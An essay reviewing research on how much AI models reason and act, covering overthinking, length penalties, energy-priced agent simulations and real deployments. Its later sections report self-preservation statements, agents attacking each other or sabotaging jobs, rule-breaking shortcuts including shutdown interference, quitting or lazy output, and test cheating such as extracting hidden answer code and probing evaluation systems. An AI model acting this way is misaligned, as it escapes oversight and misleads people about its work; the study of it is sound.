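Whether Opus stopped too soon depends on how much a correct range is worth. Moving Opus from the default setting to high adds 14 cents to the price of a task and raises the success rate by 14 percentage points. With three ranges per task, that is 0.42 more correct ranges, at about 33 cents each. Moving up to extra high adds $1.26 and 0.63 more correct ranges, at $2 each. The maximum setting adds another $1.42 with no detectable improvement. Its lower figure in the table is mostly due to runs that hit a token limit before submitting an answer. A user who values a correct range at $1 should choose high, and one who values it at $10 should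 choose extra high. The default makes sense only for someone who values a correct range at less than 33 cents or expects few tasks with missing physics.

More tokens don't help a model that can't use them well. Astra needed only 3,300 tokens because it often heated the plate gently, which kept the simulator accurate. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default, and its ranges contained the true value only 38% of the time. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports a similar difference in tic-tac-toe. GPT-5 nano at low effort used 1,055 tokens per move and played 73% of its moves optimally, while GPT-5 mini at medium effort used 763 tokens per move and played 89% optimally.

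### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, looked for the point where further reasoning stops helping. They recorded six open-weight models reasoning about mathematics, science and programming questions, cut off each piece of reasoning at many points, and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9 percentage points below the peak.

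The models could not have known where the peak would be, and picking the best of many measurements exaggerates the loss. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at each of 30 points, and each point were measured with 16 independent answers, the best point would score about 75% by luck. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses a measure that depends less on luck, and finds that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after committing to their final answer. Some of those tokens could still be worthwhile, because a check can have a positive expected value even if it usually confirms the answer.

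Such checks are harder to justify on very easy questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on questions such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. Most of the reasoning models used more than 1,300 reasoning tokens per question. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning, got 98.1% right using about 1,600 reasoning tokens per question and 95.9% right without reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B got 97.1% right using 154 tokens per question.

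On hard questions, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 14.0% to 47.7% and lengthened its answers from about 2,200 to 13,900 tokens. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points per thousand extra tokens, compared with 1.4 on the easy questions. The model used more tokens where they helped more, but it used far too many on questions it could already answer.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) also finds a loose link between effort and difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B tended to write more tokens on questions that took people longer, with a correlation of about 0.3. Switching from low to high effort raised its accuracy from 54% to 69% on the hardest third of the questions but did not help on the easiest third.

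Models are worse at judging which questions to skip. In one set of the ten-question exams described earlier, Fan and colleagues found that 32% of reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even when it could use up to 40,960 tokens on that question alone. In the 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower, by an average of 5 points, than when each question had an equal share of the budget.

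### How training sets the length of reasoning

Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that if the score depends only on whether the answer is right, a correct answer gets the same reward with 50 tokens as with 2,000. Training then favours anything that raises the chance of being right, regardless of length, so reasoning tends to get longer.

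The learning algorithm can lengthen reasoning further. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model answers the same question several times, and training favours answers that score above the group's average. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that GRPO divides the learning signal by the length of the answer. For example, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer comes to 0.01 per token over 100 tokens, but only 0.0001 per token over 10,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

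To shorten reasoning, a developer can penalise length directly. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a simple reward of this kind:

R = 1 − γL if the answer is correct, and R = 0 if it is wrong

The expected reward is the chance of being right times 1 − γL, where L is the number of tokens and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose a model can use either 500 or 4,000 tokens. On an easier question, the short answer is right 80% of the time and the long one 95%. On a harder question, the short answer is right 10% of the time and the long one 60%.

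| Penalty per token (γ) | Easier question, 500 tokens | Easier question, 4,000 tokens | Harder question, 500 tokens | Harder question, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.00001 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 0.0001 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.00025 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

With no penalty or a very small one, training favours the long answer to both questions. At a penalty of 0.0001, it favours the short answer to the easier question and the long answer to the harder one. At 0.00025, it favours the short answer to both, even though the model then gets the harder question wrong 90% of the time. The model's abilities are the same in every row, and only the developer's choice of γ changes.

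According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained three reasoning modes of the same model with different length penalties, so that each mode produces a different amount of reasoning.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

The earlier rule that a rational agent should keep thinking while computing takes no time or resources assumes that the agent can ignore unhelpful thoughts. A language model can't easily ignore its own reasoning, because it generates each new word from the text before it.

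Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models questions such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has. The answer was always two, but they surrounded the question with irrelevant probabilities or computer code. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. When they told it to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code. The probabilities affected OpenAI's o3 less, and longer reasoning improved its answers when the distraction was code.

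Gema and colleagues also let the models choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a confused model may write more and make more mistakes. On a set of logic puzzles, o3-mini did better when the researchers raised its reasoning effort, but when it chose the length itself, its longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones.

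The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, and on standard arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a stronger wish for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. This fits the idea that more thought reveals instrumental reasons to survive, but the model was only answering questions and had nothing to protect.

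Forcing a model to keep reasoning can also lower its accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), researchers added the word "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped before using its full token budget. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, early reasoning raised accuracy by 3.2% per 500 tokens, but beyond 12,000 tokens more reasoning lowered it. Accuracy on easy problems peaked at around 1,500 tokens, while hard problems benefited from up to about 8,000. Even with no reason to save tokens, this model should stop much earlier on easy problems than on hard ones.

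For newer models, the evidence that more thinking lowers accuracy is weaker than the evidence that the gains from it shrink. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, found that raising DeepSeek V4 Pro from high to maximum effort lowered its accuracy on a set of 198 science questions by 1.7 points, but that is only about three questions and could be chance. On the same set, GPT-5.5 gained only 0.3 points from high to extra-high effort, although their figures imply that it used about 1.7 times as many tokens.

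An agent that thinks too long can also miss chances to learn by acting. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) studied 4,018 attempts by AI agents to solve software problems. They scored each attempt on how much the agent deliberated instead of interacting with its environment. Agents with higher scores solved fewer problems, and reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models.

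A difficult problem could cause both long deliberation and failure, so this correlation doesn't prove that deliberation caused the failure. Comparing two attempts at the same problem is more informative. Cuadron and colleagues had a model make two low-effort attempts at each problem and kept the one with the lower overthinking score. This method solved 27.3% of the problems, nearly as many as a single high-effort attempt, and cost 43% less.

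### Giving up on hard puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models began to use fewer tokens as puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed completely, even though they had plenty of tokens left. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers made it harder by adding discs. On the easiest puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but both kinds of model failed completely on the hardest puzzles.

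*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects mainly to the test, in which some puzzles had no solution and others required answers too long for the models to write out. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2^N − 1 moves with N discs, so ten discs need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. At five tokens per move, the fifteen-disc answer would take more than 160,000 tokens. Because each move is easy to work out, the length of the solution is a poor measure of difficulty.

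If a model recognises that it can't write out the full answer, it has little reason to work through every move. The value of further computation would then be too low to justify continuing. People in the experiment on motivational intensity also held back effort when a task was impossible. But this explains the drop in reasoning only on puzzles that are impossible or whose answers are too long to write out. If a model gave up on a puzzle with a manageable solution, it may have misjudged what more thought would achieve.

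A model can also give up on an idea too early while still using many tokens. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. These models might have done better with fewer ideas and more work on each, so a token limit alone would not have fixed the problem.

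### Training models to match effort to difficulty

A penalty of γ per token treats every question alike, so developers have tried rewards that depend on the question. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each correct answer with other correct answers to the same question. As *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes the method, the reward for a correct answer falls by

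α × σ((L − mean length) / standard deviation)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.4 and the full reward is 1, a correct answer of average length receives 0.80, one a standard deviation longer receives 0.71, and one a standard deviation shorter receives 0.89. A 10,000-token answer to a hard question and a 500-token answer to an easy one therefore receive the same penalty if each is of average length for its question.

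*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two other methods. L1 puts an instruction such as "Think for n tokens" in the prompt and penalises the model in training for departing from it. The Adaptive Length Penalty measures how often the model solves a question over several attempts, and penalises length more on questions the model usually gets right. The model can therefore think longer about the others with a smaller penalty.

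These methods have to shorten the model's answers without making them less accurate. *Think Right* (2025) found that simply favouring shorter answers drastically reduced both length and accuracy. *ExpThink* (2026) tested length penalties of different strengths on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The harshest penalty gave a correct but overlong answer no reward, the same as a wrong one, and accuracy fell. When such an answer earned half the reward, the model got 82.2% of the questions right on the MATH-500 benchmark with an average of 1,417 tokens, and 28.8% on the harder AIME 2024 competition with 5,350. A weaker penalty raised accuracy by 2–7 points on most benchmarks but made responses more than 50% longer.

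The same researchers also changed how training adjusts for the spread of scores. The model was about as accurate with their adjustment as with GRPO's usual one, but the usual one produced responses 1.6 to 1.8 times as long. At least some of the extra tokens therefore contributed little to accuracy.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take and to skip it if it wasn't worth attempting. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to divide a fixed number of tokens among several problems. Under tight budgets, this raised mathematics scores by as much as 417% over the best alternative using the same base model. Models can therefore learn some of the budgeting that was missing in the shared exams, at least on problems like those they were trained on.

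Fixing one kind of error can worsen the other. Aggarwal and colleagues tried different rewards, prompts and systems that chose between reasoning and answering directly. These changes often improved results on easy questions but worsened them on hard ones, or the reverse. *Re-FORC* (2025) instead predicts the gain from further reasoning and applies the stopping rule described earlier to that prediction. The user has to decide how much gain justifies a given amount of computation, because a model's token count doesn't measure the value of its answers.

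### Habits and dislikes

A token penalty applies only during training, so the finished model loses no reward for each word it uses to answer a user. Training may have given the model a dislike of long reasoning, or only a habit, such as answering after a single check.

A model's reasoning can shrink even when the reward doesn't penalise length and the model has no aversion to effort. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) compared two learning algorithms by training the same model with each under identical settings. GRPO made the model's responses longer, while GSPO made them shorter because of how it weights long and short answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), an audio model rewarded only for its final answers gradually stopped reasoning almost entirely.

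Token counts also differ widely between models doing the same work. On a set of computer tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used about 550 reasoning tokens per task at high effort and 45 at low effort, while Gemini 3.5 Flash used about 3,900 even at low effort. The change of setting can explain the large drop for Opus 5 without any change in what the model likes or dislikes. Similarly, using thousands of tokens on a question about a steel rod doesn't show that a model enjoys thinking.

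The free recharge described earlier can't distinguish a dislike of effort from a habit, but a dislike should also affect choices that the penalty never covered. For example, a model that dislikes effort might give up points to get an easier task, or pass its reasoning to another model, as the lazy agent passed its work to a machine. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that models trained for brevity only on mathematics also gave shorter answers about science and programming, with little loss of accuracy. But a habit can also carry over to similar tasks, so this result fits either explanation.

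## Experiments in which agents pay to act

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) tested five already trained models, deducting energy from an agent's store for every token it used rather than penalising tokens during training. An agent that ran out of energy stopped running until another agent gave it some.

Each simulation lasted up to 30 rounds. In each round, the agents recommended actions to one another and then chose their own. An agent could attempt a job (one of 12 multiple-choice questions), donate energy to another agent, or idle. A correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty, and agents that solved the same job split the reward. Idling used 10 units, plus energy for the tokens the agent used to decide.

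The cost of each call to a model was

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens therefore cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 45. An easy job paid for about 6,700 tokens from the smaller model or 4,400 from the larger one, and a wrong answer paid for none.

Hansen and colleagues told the agents that survival was their primary motivation. They also told each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive runs and the group's total energy in the cooperative runs. The study can therefore show how these models pursue survival and energy when told to, but not whether either goal would arise without instructions.

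| Model | Worked, idled, donated (competitive) | Worked, idled, donated (cooperative) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 100%, 0%, 0% | 68%, 2%, 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 99%, 1%, 0% | 97%, 0%, 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100%, 0%, 0% | 90%, 1%, 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90%, 10%, 0% | 78%, 9%, 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86%, 14%, 0% | 84%, 16%, 0% |

The agents mostly worked, even when they lost energy by doing so. In the competitive runs, the three smallest models earned between 1.13 and 1.42 units for each unit they spent, and they survived all 30 rounds. Qwen3-8B earned only 0.55 and Qwen3.5-9B only 0.38, and both ran out of energy in every run, Qwen3.5-9B after about five rounds. Idling more often would only have slowed their losses, because they would still have spent tokens on discussing and deciding. To stop losing energy, they needed to write less.

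Another set of runs suggests that the energy charged per token had little influence on how much the models wrote. Hansen and colleagues removed √S from the formula for this charge, which halved it for the smallest models and cut it by two-thirds for Qwen3.5-9B. Dividing the energy each model used by its charge per token gives a rough token count. In the competitive runs, Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 10,000 tokens per round at the higher charge and 10,200 at the lower one, while Gemma4-E4B wrote about 4,200 and 4,400. The length barely changed even though the agents knew the charge and their survival depended on it. At the lower charge, however, the two larger models stopped idling in the competitive runs, and every agent survived.

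Job scarcity had no consistent effect. When Hansen and colleagues offered six jobs per round instead of 12, the three smallest models still worked at least 98% of the time in the competitive runs. Qwen3-8B idled slightly more, 15% of the time, while Qwen3.5-9B stopped idling. In the cooperative runs, the two larger models each idled 18% of the time. Average energy use fell by 16.5 units per round in the competitive runs and 18.5 in the cooperative ones, largely because choosing among six jobs took fewer tokens than choosing among 12. Each condition had only five runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

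The donations clearly reflect the instructions. No agent gave anything away in the competitive runs. When the goal was the group's total, the smaller models gave energy mainly to restart the two larger ones, and Gemma4-E4B ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs. These gifts probably reduced that total. Qwen3.5-9B earned 0.36 units per unit spent in the cooperative runs. At that rate, the group lost about 64 units for every 100 that model received and spent, so an agent maximising the group's energy would have left it switched off.

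In another test, agents could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in all. Sabotage used up the agent's turn, so its main loss was the chance to earn energy from a job.

### Foraging without an instruction to survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where a step used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and finding food brought in 50. The agents could also share energy, reproduce and attack one another. They were not told to survive, but the rules said that an agent without energy would "die" and that agents could "attack and kill" others for their energy, and the prompt asked for the agent's "thoughts and feelings". A model trained on human stories could recognise this as a struggle for survival and act as characters in such stories do.

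In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed its neighbour. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami then told the agent, in one added sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The energy costs were unchanged, so the description of the situation seems to have mattered a great deal for two of the three models. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. With so few trials, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time. In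 preliminary tests, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" made little difference, but the rule about dying remained in those tests.

In another experiment, the agents were told to fetch treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always headed for the treasure. When the path crossed a poison zone and the prompt included a warning that entering it would soon kill them, four models headed for the treasure in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the zone in every trial. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the avoidance as self-preservation overriding the task. But the agents may have avoided the poison in order to complete the task, since a dead agent can't collect treasure, or because they took the warning as an instruction to keep out.

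In a longer run of the same simulation, with two rich food patches, agents using GPT-4.1-mini became idle once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, much like Herbers's well-fed animals. Agents using GPT-4o kept exploring. The rules and the energy each action used were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the models themselves, probably from their training.

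### Written plans and actual choices

In InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, a model describes what it would do but does not act. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and other deception. Another model classifies each answer by whether it shows instrumental convergence.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning that rewarded it for answers a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 1, and Alparslan and colleagues counted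 ratings of at least 0.5 as showing instrumental convergence. If rewarding results makes a model seek power, its score should rise during the reinforcement learning stage.

| Point in training | Answers showing instrumental convergence |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
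| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The final model scored well below the earliest version. Thirteen tasks counted against the earliest version but not the final one, and only three changed the other way. The score of a larger model from the same family fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. A mathematics problem offers no money or computing power to gather, so the result fits the earlier argument that AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to seek resources. We cannot tell from this result what would happen if training rewarded a model for running a business.

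The early rise is less certain than the later fall. The version saved at step 200 had the highest of 16 scores, but the one saved before it, at step 175, scored only 34.2%. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of those from the final model but only 55% of those from step 200, little better than random guessing. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which may explain part of the fall. Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning longer, so later versions may have run out of tokens before describing a plan.

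Even a perfect judge of written answers could not tell whether the model would carry out its plan, and the model gives up nothing by describing an ambitious one. The wording of some tasks also strongly encourages such plans. For example, a task about organising a climate conference invites the model to include steps that "humans may not immediately notice".

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to the end of each InstrumentalEval task and found that it strongly affected the score. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 81.7% when told to put uninterrupted completion of its objective first, and 2.8% when forbidden to deceive or resist shutdown, though in the second case it also refused about a fifth of the tasks. A model may therefore score high on InstrumentalEval only because it has followed the suggestion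 in the task.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Instrumental Choices* by recording what agents did. They gave ten models realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke a rule. Some shortcuts involved taking resources or interfering with a shutdown. The agents used a shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used one.

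| Condition | Runs in which agents used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | 1.9% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, with the official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The agents almost never used a permitted shortcut that didn't help with the task, which suggests that they valued the shortcut as a means of completing it. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. When the official procedure was blocked, they completed the task in only 12% of runs. The study didn't penalise effort, so the agents weren't stopping to save it. Some were evidently following the rule, as when GPT-5.5 reported a budget shortfall instead of taking another team's credits, and others may have been unable to use the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as estimates of risk in real use.

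### Trained agents that stand still

Researchers can more easily find out why an agent is inactive if it learned from scratch through reinforcement learning, because it doesn't have the habits that language models pick up from human text.

*Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) considers training simulated pedestrians with their energy use as the only reward signal. With a discount of 1% per step, the best policy is to stand still, even though a pedestrian uses energy while standing and should use less overall by walking to its goal, which ends the exercise early.

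A simple case illustrates why. Suppose walking uses 3 units of energy per step, standing uses 1, the goal is 100 steps away and the exercise ends after 400 steps. Without discounting, the pedestrian uses 300 units by walking to the goal and 400 by standing, so it should walk. With the discount, walking has a weighted total of

3 × (1 − 0.99^100) / 0.01 ≈ 190

and standing has a weighted total of

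(1 − 0.99^400) / 0.01 ≈ 98

so it should stand. The energy that walking saves comes too late to count for much. A pedestrian that learns to stand still under these rules has learned correctly, and the designer has chosen the wrong reward.

A pedestrian can also stand still because learning has failed. Early in training, it hasn't learned which way to go. If it walks in the wrong direction, it uses more energy than standing would and still doesn't arrive. It may therefore settle on standing before it learns that reaching the goal saves energy. In the case without discounting, this would be a mistake, because walking to the goal would save 100 units.

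*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) deals with both problems in training a walking robot. The robot was rewarded mainly for being at a target when time ran out, and was penalised along the way, more heavily while it walked. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run. Discounting favours this delay, because at 1% per step a penalty 200 steps away counts for only 13% as much as an immediate one. The researchers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target. They also rewarded movement in the right direction early in training, so that the robot would discover what walking could achieve.

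Removing the penalty on movement can favour forceful action. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) compares ordinary controllers with ones that can only push at full force in one direction or the other. With no penalty on action, the full-force controller swung a pendulum upright faster than the ordinary one. With a penalty, it kept losing reward after the pendulum was up, because it could not push gently. The paper recommends choosing such penalties carefully, since a bad choice can make an agent perform worse at its task.

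### Leaving the work to others

An agent in a team may also do nothing because another agent might do the work. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) studies this with a labour game in which a team must complete U units of work within T steps. At each step, every agent either does one unit and receives a penalty, or idles. If the team fails, each agent receives a larger penalty. The penalty for working is for the work itself, since an idle agent has nothing else to do with its time.

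In the main experiment, each of four agents lost 1 if the team failed. A unit of work had a penalty of 1/12 for agents A and B, 1/6 for C and 1/2 for D. If a job took ten units, A would lose 10/12 ≈ 0.83 by doing all of it, which is better than losing 1. C would lose 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so it would rather let the team fail. C would do two units to prevent failure, losing 0.33, but it can't be sure that the others will do the remaining eight.

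A has no reason to start early either, because another agent may do some of the work first. It can safely wait until ten steps remain, which is just enough time to finish alone. According to the theory, A and B both do one unit at that point, and each learns that the other is willing to work. Eight units remain, which the two can do in four steps, so they stop again until four steps remain and then finish just in time. The delay protects both from free-riding, because by then the team would fail if either left work to the other.

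But it is less clear why both should start with ten steps left. If only B starts, B can finish alone and A loses nothing. If neither starts, neither can finish alone any more, and the theory predicts that the team will fail.

| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | Each loses 0.42 | A loses 0.83, B loses 0 |
| A waits | A loses 0, B loses 0.83 | Each loses 1 |

This is the game of chicken, in which each player does best by holding out while the other gives way. A should wait if it is sure that B will start, and start if it is sure that B will wait. A cannot predict which B will do from self-interest alone.

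When Schiavone and colleagues trained four agents on the game, agents A and B each did about half the work and usually finished close to the deadline. C and D did less than one unit per game on average. Discounting can't explain the delay, because the researchers gave later penalties the same weight as earlier ones. The deadlines were only two to four steps longer than one agent would need to do the whole job, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer delays. In theory, a team with no deadline would put the job off forever.

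C and D were idle in the labour game mainly because of the penalty for work. When the researchers cut the penalty for each agent's first unit by 90% and trained the agents under this rule, C and D did about one unit each per game, so they were able to learn to work. This result matters because a failure to learn could also have explained their idleness. When every member of a team receives the same reward, a member that stands still does well whenever its teammates succeed, and its own clumsy first attempts may lower the team's score, so it may never learn to help.

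In another version, every agent could see the others' penalties. C and D again did more, and C contributed substantially, but the team failed more often. Schiavone and colleagues suggest that full information created a game of chicken, in which each agent held out for the others to do the work.

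## What AI systems in use have done

In late 2023, ChatGPT users began to complain that GPT-4, the model behind it, had become lazy. In a post that Digital Trends reprinted, one user described asking for a table and getting only its first three lines. Griffin (2023), in *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy*, reported that people who asked for code sometimes got a fragment and were told to fill in the rest.

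OpenAI replied on 8 December that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". In later posts quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, the company said that a problem might affect only some prompts and take a long time to notice. Some users suspected a "winter break", in which the model did less because the date was in December. According to CIO Dive, Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, got longer answers from GPT-4 Turbo when the prompt implied that it was May, but some users had trouble reproducing this.

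After a software update in February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024). If he was right, the laziness was a quirk of a particular version, not a consequence of intelligence. GPT-4 probably wasn't leaving rows out of tables to save effort for something better either, because it had no other use for that effort.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to one of the company's most capable models, gives advice for when the model ends its turn before the work is done and for when easy requests take too long. The same model can apparently do too little on some tasks and too much on others.

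Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests, according to Kowalski's *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (2026). Kowalski takes the figure from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. The figure is second-hand and doesn't show why the model quit. It may have disliked the work, thought the experiment unnecessary, or objected to it.

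### Who pays for the effort

Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer or act. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends medium effort for most tasks with its Opus 5.5 model. Higher settings usually cost more because developers pay for each token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so 50,000 tokens cost $2. An optional fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price, which suggests that some customers will pay more to wait less.

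Whether a provider gains from a longer answer depends on how the customer pays. If she pays a fixed monthly fee, the provider has to pay for the computing power that each extra token uses. A longer answer brings in more money when she pays by the token, but she may switch to a rival that does the same job for less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens", which lets subscribers do more within their usage limits. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own test of long professional assignments, with 22% fewer output tokens. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%, so the output for those assignments would cost about 38% less.

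Customers want finished work, however, and a model that stops too early can cost them more. Suppose a short attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, while a longer one costs $1.60 and succeeds 90% of the time. A customer who can recognise failure and try again pays an average of $2 per finished job with short attempts and about $1.78 with longer ones, so she should choose the model that works longer. If she can't recognise failure, she may wrongly choose the short attempt because it looks cheaper, and a model that hides its failures makes this mistake more likely.

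Training also pushes models to finish jobs, since it usually rewards success, though developers may add a penalty for each token. Together, these pressures favour models that use little computation per finished job. They favour leaving a job undone only if neither the customer nor the training process can detect it.

A model that needs less computation may also be able to do more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, in which models tried to take control of part of a simulated company network. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time,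 but took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so an operator could pay for two of its break-ins for less than the cost of one by GPT-6 Astra.

### Cheating to save work or to raise a score

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

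METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
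|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

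Cheating on tests is consistent with both views of a rational agent. An agent that minimises computation and action might copy the expected answer to save hours of work, and one that actively pursues a high score might do the same, even against the tester's wishes.

To tell whether a model cheats to save effort or because cheating succeeds more often, we would need to know what it does when cheating takes more work than the task. Suppose success is worth 100 units of utility. Honest work takes 100 units of effort and succeeds 60% of the time, while cheating takes 10 units and succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that loses 0.5 units of utility per unit of effort expects 60 − 50 = 10 from honest work and 90 − 5 = 85 from cheating. An agent that loses no utility from effort expects 60 and 90, so both agents cheat. If the tester raises the effort needed to cheat to 200 units, the first agent expects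 90 − 100 = −10 from cheating and goes back to honest work, while the second still expects 90 and cheats.

At least one model has put a lot of effort into cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service and tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems instead of stopping. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A model that cheated only to avoid work would have had little reason to go this far.

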